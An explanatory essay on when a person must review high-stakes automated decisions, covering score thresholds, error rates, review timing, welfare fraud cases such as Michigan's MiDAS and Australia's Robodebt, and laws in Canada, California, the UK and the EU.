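# Human review before high-stakes automated decisions take effect, and the control of score thresholds

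## Scores, thresholds and the point at which a person decides

Organisations that deal with large numbers of people often use a statistical model to pick out the cases that need attention. The model gives each case a score, and a rule with a cut-off, called the threshold, turns that score into an action, such as paying a claim, stopping a bank transfer or passing a file to a member of staff. Some of these actions do little harm when the score is wrong, but others can leave a family without income, and many organisations want a person to decide before those take effect. How well that works depends partly on the person and partly on the threshold, because the threshold determines which cases the person sees.

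*What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives two examples. In one, an insurer uses software to analyse drivers' social media posts, converts the result into a risk score and bases the premium on that score. In the other, a hospital's system sorts incoming patients into urgency categories, which the hospital uses to triage them.

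### From a model to an action

People who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance on their first payment, and DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool dated December 2025, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past advances. The model estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the request before any money is paid. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. DWP approves other requests automatically, unless a separate fraud control picks them out. *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, also describes the tool as flagging claimants who score above a threshold, but the record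 does not give the figure.

Scores vary in their scale and in what a high number means. Rotterdam's welfare model, which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed, turned 315 inputs about a person into a number between 0 and 1. In the fraud examples here, a higher score means more suspicion. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), the score represents confidence that software has read a document correctly, so output at or above the threshold passes automatically and people check what falls below it.

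Reaching a score threshold can also change who has the power to decide. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about children who may be at risk and choose which to investigate. A model estimates, among other things, the risk that a child will end up in out-of-home placement. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), if the placement score is 18 or more, the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case, but the score does not open an investigation by itself.

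### An invented agency

The running example from here on is an invented benefits agency that scores 100,000 claims a month from 0 to 100. Of these claims, 2,000 are fraudulent. Each month 1,000 claims reach the agency's threshold of 90, of which 600 are fraudulent and 400 are legitimate. The agency pays the other 99,000 automatically.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (90 or more) | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
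| Paid automatically (below 90) | 1,400 | 97,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The 400 legitimate claims above the line are false positives, or cases wrongly flagged, and the 1,400 fraudulent claims below it are false negatives, or cases wrongly left unflagged. Which kind of error matters more depends on what the system is used for. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) contrasts a bank that annoys a customer by flagging a genuine payment with a screening system that misses a breast cancer.

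Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Recall is the share of fraud cases that the model flags, here 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. An agency that publishes only its precision can look far more effective than it is. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The agency handles 98,200 of its 100,000 claims correctly, or 98.2%, but it would still get 98% right if it switched the model off and paid every claim.

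A score of 90 means a 90% chance of fraud only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among cases given a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out as predicted, and likewise at every other value. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) expresses calibration at a score *s* as P(Y = 1 | p(x) = *s*) = *s*, where p(x) is a case's score and Y = 1 means that the prediction is true of that case. The invented agency's model isn't calibrated. If it were, at least 900 of the 1,000 flagged claims would be fraudulent, but only 600 are. The score is still useful for ranking claims, since fraud is thirty times as common among flagged claims as among all claims.

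This kind of miscalibration also appears in recent AI systems. *READY or Not* (2026), which examines when organisations can let AI agents work without review, compared systems' stated confidence with how often they succeeded on their own. For "yes" verdicts, average confidence was 0.89, close to the success rate of 0.86. For verdicts that a case was medically ambiguous, average confidence was still 0.80, but the success rate was 0.34. A threshold of 0.75 on stated confidence would look cautious but let through many errors.

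Real agencies can't fill in the table with such certainty. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) treats a referral as correct when a human decision maker then refuses payment, so its measure of precision depends on whether those refusals are right. The bottom half of the table is harder to fill in because nobody has looked at most of the claims in it. DWP does mix a control group into its reviewers' work, and reports that the model is around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. But its permanent secretary told a parliamentary committee that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, and that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Without knowing the total amount of fraud,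 nobody can work out what share of it those rejections represent.

The invented agency's 60% precision may also be too high. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports an Administrative Fairness Lab finding that only 21% of reviews of existing Universal Credit claims identify a payment error. DWP is now testing a model to choose which of those claims to review.

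### The threshold for acting and the threshold for asking a person

An organisation can set two thresholds on the same scale. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the usual arrangement in financial fraud work. The institution automatically approves transactions that score below the lower threshold and automatically blocks those that score above the upper one, and an analyst decides the cases in between. The lower threshold therefore determines when a case goes to a person, and the upper one determines when the institution acts against the customer without a person deciding.

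*Fragility-aware Classification* derives the same three zones for medical cases from the costs of each kind of error and of manual review. If review costs too much relative to the errors it prevents, the middle zone, where a person decides, disappears, and a single threshold separates automatic yes from automatic no. The derivation makes the strong assumption that reviewers never make mistakes. When the middle zone remains, its two thresholds serve different purposes, and an organisation can move one without moving the other.

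The invented agency has only one threshold. It sends a claim to a caseworker when the score reaches 90, and it never refuses a claim on the score alone.

Sometimes, though, the same score both sends a case to a human reviewer and triggers a penalty. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), a diagram of DWP's process, shows high-scoring cases going to a reviewer "while payment of benefit paused". The claimant's payments therefore stopped before the reviewer opened the file. In January 2024 Neil Couling, the senior official responsible for Universal Credit, told MPs about cases selected for extra checking: "We used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend." The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), on a freedom of information request, reproduces his words, and the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*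 connects them to claims flagged by the department's AI tool.

The change was incomplete. In a written answer later that month, *Social Security Benefits*, Maynard (2024) said for the government that DWP may still suspend payments when evidence arrives late or when there is a high risk of fraud or error. The second exception is broad because the system is built to find high-risk claims.

Suppose the invented agency used a single threshold, stopping payment on every claim that scored 90 or above and also sending it to a caseworker. An official who lowered the threshold to 85 so that staff could review more claims would also stop more people's payments, even if the official wanted only the extra reviews.

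### Before, after, or during a hold

Human review can come at different points, and the useful question is what is already in force while the reviewer is looking.

Under blocking review, also called the gate, the adverse outcome does not take effect until a person has recorded a decision. EDPS considers that oversight can matter most during live operation, because an operator can still step in before the system's output takes effect. DWP's check on advances is a gate because no request is refused without an employee's decision. The review still delays payment, and a new claimant has no earlier payment to fall back on. According to DWP, the median delay for flagged requests that staff go on to approve is one day longer than for automatic approvals. That is short, but the median does not rule out much longer waits.

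After-the-fact review looks at decisions already in force, through appeals, complaints or sampling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and no person looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. Sampling is more systematic than waiting for complaints, but EDPS calls it "inherently retrospective", because the harm may already have happened when a reviewer finds an error, and people outside the sample may never learn of errors in their cases. In the worst case, all the checking is left to the people harmed. PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* reports that a fraud detection system Michigan adopted in 2013 made roughly 48,000 accusations against recipients of unemployment insurance without human intervention,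 five times as many as under the previous system.

The hybrid imposes a reversible hold at once and requires a person to decide within a fixed time. For example, a bank may freeze a suspicious transfer and have an analyst review it within a day. The immediate hold is meant to prevent losses that may be permanent, such as money leaving an account. Both conditions matter. Without a deadline, a hold amounts to a refusal that no person has had to approve. Stevens's *Risky business*, written for the Child Poverty Action Group, reports that claimants flagged as a high fraud risk had their benefit suspended for months, and cites an MP who had heard from 29 constituents with payments suspended "indefinitely".

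Decisions can also be harder to reverse than they seem. In 2024 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, piloted the use of travel records to find people who had left the country but still received Child Benefit, and in August 2025 it began the first rollout. It suspended payments first and asked claimants to prove their eligibility afterwards. By October it had suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* (2026), and more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments during the first rollout. Some reported financial and emotional effects from the sudden loss of income, which restoring the payments did not undo. Since March 2026 HMRC has given people a month to prove eligibility before it suspends payments. A match between two databases, rather than a score,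 triggered the suspensions, but the harm came from stopping payments before checking eligibility.

The invented agency flags 400 legitimate claimants each month, and what happens to them depends on the arrangement it chooses. With a gate, they wait for review, and a competent caseworker then pays them. With after-the-fact review, the agency refuses all 400 immediately, and those who know how to appeal may get their money back. With the hybrid, they go unpaid until the deadline at the latest, provided that somebody enforces it.

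### Which decisions are critical

A gate takes staff time and delays everyone waiting behind it, so organisations usually reserve it for a critical tier of decisions, those whose errors are grave or hard to undo. "Critical tier" is a practitioners' term with no fixed legal meaning. UK data protection law instead uses "significant decision" for one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and has its own tests for whether a human was meaningfully involved. Under the ICO's draft guidance, approving or refusing a benefit is a significant decision, and an automated freeze on a bank account can be one too. A temporary hold may therefore belong in the critical tier, whatever the organisation calls it.

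A decision belongs in the tier because of its consequences, however confident the score. If the invented agency bought a perfectly calibrated model and refused every claim that scored 99, about one in a hundred of those refusals would be wrong. Mistakes would be less frequent at 99 than at 60, but someone wrongly refused would lose just as much.

Some recent proposals build this separation into the routing of cases. The rule in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) allows automation only when a case passes several separate tests, including one for confidence and one for risk, so extra confidence can't make up for a risk that is too high. Deng goes further and denies that a score can justify automation at all. He uses the score only to rank cases. Whether a range of scores can be automated depends on recent random audits of how often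 the automatic action would be wrong, and if the audits are too few or too old, the cases stay with analysts. He tested this with simulated audits on public datasets, so he has not yet shown that a working agency could keep up the supply of audits. Still, it seems right to apply the principle well before the statistics are in place.

### What the gate does not reach

DWP's record of its advances model states that there is always a human decision and no automated decision-making, but it also mentions requests that are "approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if the first refers to flagged requests. Any human review protects only the cases that the threshold sends to it. In the invented agency, a caseworker with perfect judgement could clear all 400 legitimate claimants above the threshold and stop all 600 fraudulent claims there, but would never see the 1,400 fraudulent claims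 below it.

The limit can also move without any change to the review step. Suppose the agency, short of caseworkers, added an upper threshold and automatically refused claims scoring 98 or higher. The same staff would review the remaining claims with the same form and instructions, but no one would review the claims with the highest scores. Some of those claims would be legitimate, and the claimants would lose their payments without a person having made the decision.

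## Deciding which decisions need review before they take effect

Whether a decision needs human review before it takes effect depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do before it is corrected, and on whether a reviewer would decide better than the machine. Six tests help answer both questions.

### Six tests

The first consideration is how serious an error would be, because a trivial error rarely justifies review before a decision takes effect. The invented agency might respond to the same flag by asking the claimant for another payslip, refusing the claim, or recording a finding of fraud and adding a penalty. A mistaken request for a payslip wastes an afternoon, a mistaken refusal deprives the claimant of a month's income, and a mistaken fraud finding can affect them for years. Nowak (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AllotNet*, a proposal for software that helps allocate humanitarian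 aid. He argues that technology can change the work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must change it slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid.

The next test is reversibility. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions showed that a decision is not necessarily reversible just because the money can be paid back. The practical way to apply this test is to estimate when a correction would actually arrive and what harm it would leave unrepaired.

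Harm also builds at different speeds. A household suffers more with each rent payment it misses, while the total harm across households grows with the number of wrong decisions the system makes before anyone notices a pattern. If the agency automates refusals and takes half a year to spot the problem, its 400 wrong flags a month will lead to 2,400 wrong refusals. One caseworker repeatedly making the same mistake would do much less harm in that time.

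The fourth test is whether the person affected will know about the error and contest it. Some people never find out. A job applicant dropped by a filter usually can't tell that from an ordinary rejection. Others receive a notice that gives no reason or arrives after the deadline for objecting. An appeal system protects only the people who learn of the error in time and contest it.

Delay is the main argument against reviewing decisions before they take effect, and the harm it does depends on what happens to the case in the meantime. If the agency is already paying a claimant, it can keep paying, at its own expense, until a caseworker decides. A new claimant has to wait without payment. Reviewing refusals of new claims before they take effect will prevent wrong refusals but will not speed up payment, so the review needs a deadline.

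The last test is whether the reviewer has, or can get, information that the model lacks. In 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked fraud findings that its computer system had raised and its staff had then handled. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, when only a weekly breakdown could show whether the person had worked while claiming. In another 15%, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. A reviewer who can telephone a claimant or an employer can therefore add a good deal. One who sees only the score and the same averaged wages will probably repeat the error, and the review will delay the decision without improving it.

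### What appeals correct and what a gate prevents

The agency's 400 wrong flags show why the fourth test matters. Suppose the agency refuses all 1,000 flagged claims automatically and relies on appeals to correct mistakes. If 10% of the 400 legitimate claimants appeal and 80% of those 40 appeals succeed, the agency corrects 32 wrong refusals and leaves 368 in place.

Now suppose the agency uses a gate instead, and the caseworkers correct 70% of the wrong flags, which is their catch rate. They prevent 280 wrong refusals and let 120 through. Those 120 people can still appeal, and at the same rates about ten of them would win.

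Appeals correct a share of wrong refusals equal to the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, here 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. The gate prevents 70% of wrong refusals, so 87.5% of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal for appeals alone to match it. Better forms and free advice might double or triple an appeal rate of 10%, but they are unlikely to bring it close to 87.5%.

The gate also takes staff time and delays decisions. If each review takes half an hour, 1,000 reviews a month take 500 hours. The gate corrects 248 more errors than appeals do, so the agency uses about two hours of staff time for each additional correction, less any time it saves on hearing appeals. If review takes three days, the 400 legitimate claimants wait a total of 1,200 days. That delay is a burden on people without savings, but a lighter one than 368 refusals that nobody corrects.

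If reviewers also wrongly clear 10% of the 600 fraudulent claims, the agency pays 60 claims that automatic refusal would have stopped. Leaving staff time and delay aside, review before refusal is still the better choice unless paying one fraudulent claim does more harm than about four wrong refusals.

That conclusion depends heavily on the catch rate. At 15%, the caseworkers would prevent 60 wrong refusals, only 28 more than appeals correct, and might still clear 60 frauds. Nobody should assume a 70% catch rate without measuring what share of wrong refusals the reviewers catch.

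### How many people appeal

The appeal rate of 10% is close to figures from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are privately run alternatives to the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and they often require doctors to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

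By these figures, about 9% of denials, some 380,000, changed on appeal, and about 3.6 million were not appealed. The data cover decisions by both staff and software, so they don't show how accurate automated denials are.

Appealed cases aren't a random sample of denials, so the 80.7% can't be applied to all 4.1 million to conclude that insurers wrongly denied more than three million requests. People with strong cases, persistent doctors or a lot at stake are presumably more likely to appeal. As KFF points out, some original requests may also have lacked the documents needed to justify the service, in which case the denial was reasonable given what the insurer had at the time.

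The rates also vary widely between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health, while the share of appealed denials that were overturned ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs and which requires approval for far fewer services, 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. A high success rate is a reason to examine denials that nobody appealed, but only a random sample of them would show how many were wrong.

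### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan eventually went back to the cases that nobody had appealed. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. Before then, staff had made fraud findings sparingly. A contractor recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

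The software compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earned $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a quarter and then lost the job. MiDAS would show earnings of $400 in every week, including the five in which the worker earned nothing and truthfully claimed benefit.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen email got 10 days to answer, and those who used the post got 14. If the claimant didn't answer, the system found intentional fraud. It also found fraud if the claimant picked certain multiple-choice answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty could reach four times the overpayment. One claimant faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and another $28,380 in penalties.

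People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding too late. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits. The emails told them to check their online accounts but didn't mention fraud. Even appealing on time didn't always stop the agency from collecting. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes a man who protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund anyway, and three months later it declared its findings void.

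The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. That November the US Department of Labor found that Michigan had violated federal law, in part by finding intentional fraud without having staff assess the claimant's credibility and intent.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) showed the scale of the error. The agency rechecked 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

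| How the agency first decided the case | Cases rechecked | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives the widely repeated error rate of 93%, but the rate in the agency's completed review was 85%.

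A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended fraud. According to the district court, reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to respond, whatever the facts of the case. The percentages therefore show what share of accusations the agency could not support, which is what matters for a system that imposed fraud penalties, but not what share of claimants had made no mistake.

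The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, though the program may have referred a different kind of case to them. It also suggests that human involvement was far from enough. Staff could decide cases by applying the same rules as the software. In one case, an employee swore that she had made the decision, but the record showed that a batch process closed the case about four hours after a colleague opened it. The number of fully automated decisions is also in dispute. PBS gives a figure of roughly 48,000 accusations without human intervention, compared with the agency's 40,195. In court, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might count as automatic.

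Correcting the errors took far longer than the two years the system operated. The agency finished its review in August 2017. State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that officials were still trying to find about 500 people they owed money. A $20 million settlement for some 3,000 people followed in January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began. Carr explains that the settlement addressed harms that refunds had not repaired, including lost homes, repossessed vehicles and bankruptcies.

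In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court considered four claimants who did not lose money until months or years after the fraud finding and had several levels of appeal available in between. The judges granted two agency supervisors immunity partly for that reason. The agency had plenty of time to have a person check each case, but nobody had to do so unless the claimant objected. Requiring review before collection would have placed very little burden on the state, since it had paid out the benefits long before.

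### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, a Department of Human Services scheme to recover overpaid welfare going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme averaged a person's income over time, which misrepresents anyone with irregular work for the same reason as in Michigan. Australia's Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the scheme's initial automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

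By Christmas 2016 the government had expanded the scheme from a limited release to more than 20,000 debt notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. If a human check had taken an hour per notice, the department would have needed more than 500 full-time staff to maintain that rate. It would probably have sent far fewer notices. Even if the checks had only slowed the scheme, they would have limited the damage before the public and the courts responded.

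The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). As in Michigan, these figures cover demands that the state couldn't justify, and some of the people may still have been overpaid.

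APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, notes that the robodebt scheme was already under heavy public attack by the end of 2016. Yet the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce all debts based on averaged income to zero, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. It paid about A$112 million in settlement in 2022, and the claimants' lawyers sought more after the inquiry produced new evidence. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, as Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records.

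The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the scheme unlawfully demanded. It also reports that some people went without food and others took their own lives, harms that no later payment could correct.

Human review before Robodebt's debts took effect could have stopped many of them if officials had the power to reject averaged income as proof and the time to ask employers for the actual pay dates. Officials ordered to accept averaged income would have approved most of the same debts, only more slowly. Where the rule itself is unlawful, however, it should be withdrawn rather than kept in place with case-by-case review.

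### When waiting does the harm

Requiring human review before a decision takes effect would be a bad mistake in some settings, most clearly in payment-card fraud. A shop needs an answer within seconds, and no analyst can study the purchase in that time, so requiring review would mean either letting every suspicious payment through or keeping the customer waiting at the till. A wrong decline is usually a small error, because the customer learns of it at once and can often fix it by confirming the purchase on a phone. The customer also knows who is holding the card, information that neither the model nor an analyst has.

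Urgent clinical alerts are similar. If software detects that a hospital patient may be deteriorating, requiring someone to approve the alert before it reaches the ward could delay urgent care. The alert only brings a clinician to the bedside, and the clinician decides on treatment. False alarms still do harm, because staff who hear too many start to ignore them, but prior approval is a poor remedy for that. EDPS says that, in general, oversight works only if the operator has enough time to react, and cites a warning by Crootof and colleagues that slow humans can cancel out the speed that made a system useful.

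A simple comparison captures the trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *L* the loss from waiting for review when it is right, and *H* the harm from acting before review when it is wrong. Acting first does less expected harm when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Suppose one flagged card purchase in five is fraudulent, a missed fraud costs £300 and a wrong decline causes £10 worth of trouble. On average, waiting for review then costs £60 per flag and declining costs £8, so the bank should decline flagged purchases at once even though four flags in five are wrong.

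The same formula can support stopping benefits before review. At the invented agency, *p* is 0.6, so suspending payment first does less expected harm unless *H* is more than 1.5 times *L*. A month's benefit is worth far more to a family that lives on it than to the agency that pays it, and the agency can recover at least some wrong payments later. Once *H* includes rent arrears and missed meals, it will often exceed 1.5 times *L*, though an official who counted only money might well conclude that suspension was justified.

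Organisations should therefore have to show that delay would cause harm before they rely on urgency. If it would, they can use a reversible hold with a deadline. Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt could have met that standard. Both pursued money that the state had paid out long before, and waiting a few more weeks would have barely changed the chance of recovering it.

### The one-sided gate

People often suffer when a benefit or treatment is late or wrongly refused, but a quick approval rarely hurts them. An organisation can therefore use a one-sided gate, which lets the system approve cases without waiting for review but leaves every refusal to a person.

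The invented agency already works this way. If every decision needed review before it took effect, its caseworkers would face a hundred times as many cases. Medicare Advantage insurers could gain from the same arrangement, since they approved 48.7 million of their 52.8 million requests in full. Some insurers already exempt doctors with good records from requesting approval.

Nowak states the principle as a rule for aid software, which "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. He has not yet trained his model on real data, so the rule is still a design commitment with no field results.

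A one-sided gate lets some wrong grants through, such as the agency's 1,400 undetected frauds, in exchange for speed. That may be reasonable for a benefit payment, but it would be reckless for a firearms licence, where a wrong grant could get someone else killed. For decisions like that, a person should approve grants as well as denials.

When a budget can't cover everyone, a low ranking can amount to a refusal even though nobody decided to refuse. Nowak cites Togo's Novissi programme, which ranked households by mobile-phone data to reach the poorest. As deployed, it missed 53% of the households it should have reached. A rule against automatic rejection would have done little for them unless someone also had to review the lowest-ranked households. Even without a fixed budget, flagged claims that sit unread can have the same effect as refusals.

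Which outputs need review also depends on which are dangerous, and for a symptom checker the dangerous output is reassurance. EDPS recounts concerns from England's healthcare regulator that Babylon Health's chatbot had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. The software should be free to tell someone to seek urgent care without review, but only a clinician should tell a person with worrying symptoms to stay at home.

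### Choosing an arrangement

A statute may require a gate whatever the six tests suggest. Where the organisation has a choice, the tests lead to arrangements like these.

| Situation | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision does grave or lasting harm, many people won't contest it, and a reviewer can find out more | Gate before the adverse outcome, with a deadline | Refusing a benefit or recording a fraud finding |
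| The harm is grave, but the reviewer has only the machine's evidence | No adverse decision until someone obtains better evidence | A debt calculated from averaged income |
| Waiting does serious harm and the organisation can reverse its action | Immediate hold, with a human decision by a fixed time | Freezing a suspicious transfer |
| Waiting does serious harm and a wrong action would be hard to reverse | Reviewers on duty at all hours, with only the mildest protective step before they decide | Removing a child who may be in danger |
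| The error is small, obvious to the person and easy to undo | Automatic decision, with sampling and a quick way to object | Declining one card purchase |
| The outcome favours the person and wrong grants are tolerable | Automatic grant, with sampling | Paying a claim that scores below 90 |

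## Which laws require a person before the decision takes effect

Laws on automated decisions use similar phrases about human involvement but require different things. Canada's federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, requires a human to make the final decision when the impact on people is high. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, as long as the person affected can ask for a human to review the decision. The EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, mostly requires human oversight of the system rather than human approval of each case.

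Of these rules, only the Canadian one requires a human decision before the outcome takes effect. Under such a requirement, an organisation that offers an appeal instead breaks the law from the first case, however good the appeal is.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What it requires of a person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive, Levels III and IV | Federal administrative decisions with high or very high impact | Make the final decision | April 2020 |
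| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' refusals of care as medically unnecessary | Make the determination, as a licensed professional | January 2025 |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the machine's output if the employer "primarily relies" on it | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Action on a remote biometric identification | Confirm the match, separately from a second person | 2 December 2027 |
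| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a meaningful part beforehand, unless an exception applies | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | Review on request, with stricter rules for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Businesses' decisions on lending, housing, education, work and healthcare | Decide beforehand, or else the business must generally offer an opt-out or a human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
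| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Significant decisions in areas such as employment | Review after an adverse decision | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rest of Article 14 | Use of high-risk AI systems | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Laws that put the person first

Canada's rule depends on an impact level from I to IV. Before a federal department puts a system into use, it must answer a questionnaire and publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* turns the answers into a percentage score, and each level corresponds to a range of scores. The questions cover the rights, health and economic interests at stake, and how lasting and reversible the effects are.

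At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, humans must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. Level III begins roughly where effects change from short-term and reversible to ongoing and hard to reverse.

So Canada uses a score and a cut-off to determine whether a person must decide, and the department that wants to automate answers the questions that produce the score. A department could call the loss of a month's benefit reversible because it can repay the money, and end up at Level II. HMRC's experience with Child Benefit suggests this would be a mistake. The main protection against it is publicity, because from Level II upwards the department must consult outside experts and publish their review or a summary, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

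The directive covers systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so it still applies when an officer signs the decision. It does not define what makes an officer's decision genuine, though it requires training courses at Level III and recurring training at Level IV. The directive is an instruction to departments rather than an act of Parliament, and the Treasury Board chooses the consequences for a department that ignores it. These requirements come from the 2023 text, which the government amended on 24 June 2025. The summary of the amendments in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

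California's SB 1120 is narrower and stricter. It bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law requires a person only for these adverse decisions, so the software can still approve requests.

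SB 1120 applies to insurers that California regulates. A separate federal rule requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. Medicare Advantage insurers still overturn most of the denials that people appeal. This suggests, but does not prove, that denials can be unreliable even when the law requires a qualified reviewer.

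Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies someone by comparing, for instance, a face on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a football stadium lawfully used cameras to look for banned supporters, two trained employees would each have to check a match before anyone turned the person away. The checks have to be separate because a reviewer who sees a colleague's answer may just agree with it.

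However, the requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In those settings, a wrong match can lead to arrest or detention.

### California's rule on dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, a year after he vetoed a broader bill. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. The definition of a system is broad and, according to a summary in the National Law Review, could cover productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer ratings.

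The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must also state that a human has corroborated the output, so in practice the check has to come first.

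Letting the reviewer choose between the original data and other evidence weakens the rule. A manager could corroborate a low productivity score with the same scanner records that produced it, and would then miss a faulty scanner. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. That version also covered "deactivation", the usual word for shutting a gig worker out of an app, but the final law exempts gig workers.

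The statute does not define "primarily relies". Suppose a warehouse's software flags a worker for a productivity score below the firm's threshold, and a supervisor who has also seen the worker arrive late signs the dismissal. A court could ask how much weight the supervisor gave the score, but then an employer might avoid the duty by adding another reason to the file. Or it could ask whether the worker would have kept the job without the score, and almost any dismissal that began with a flag might then count as primarily relying on it.

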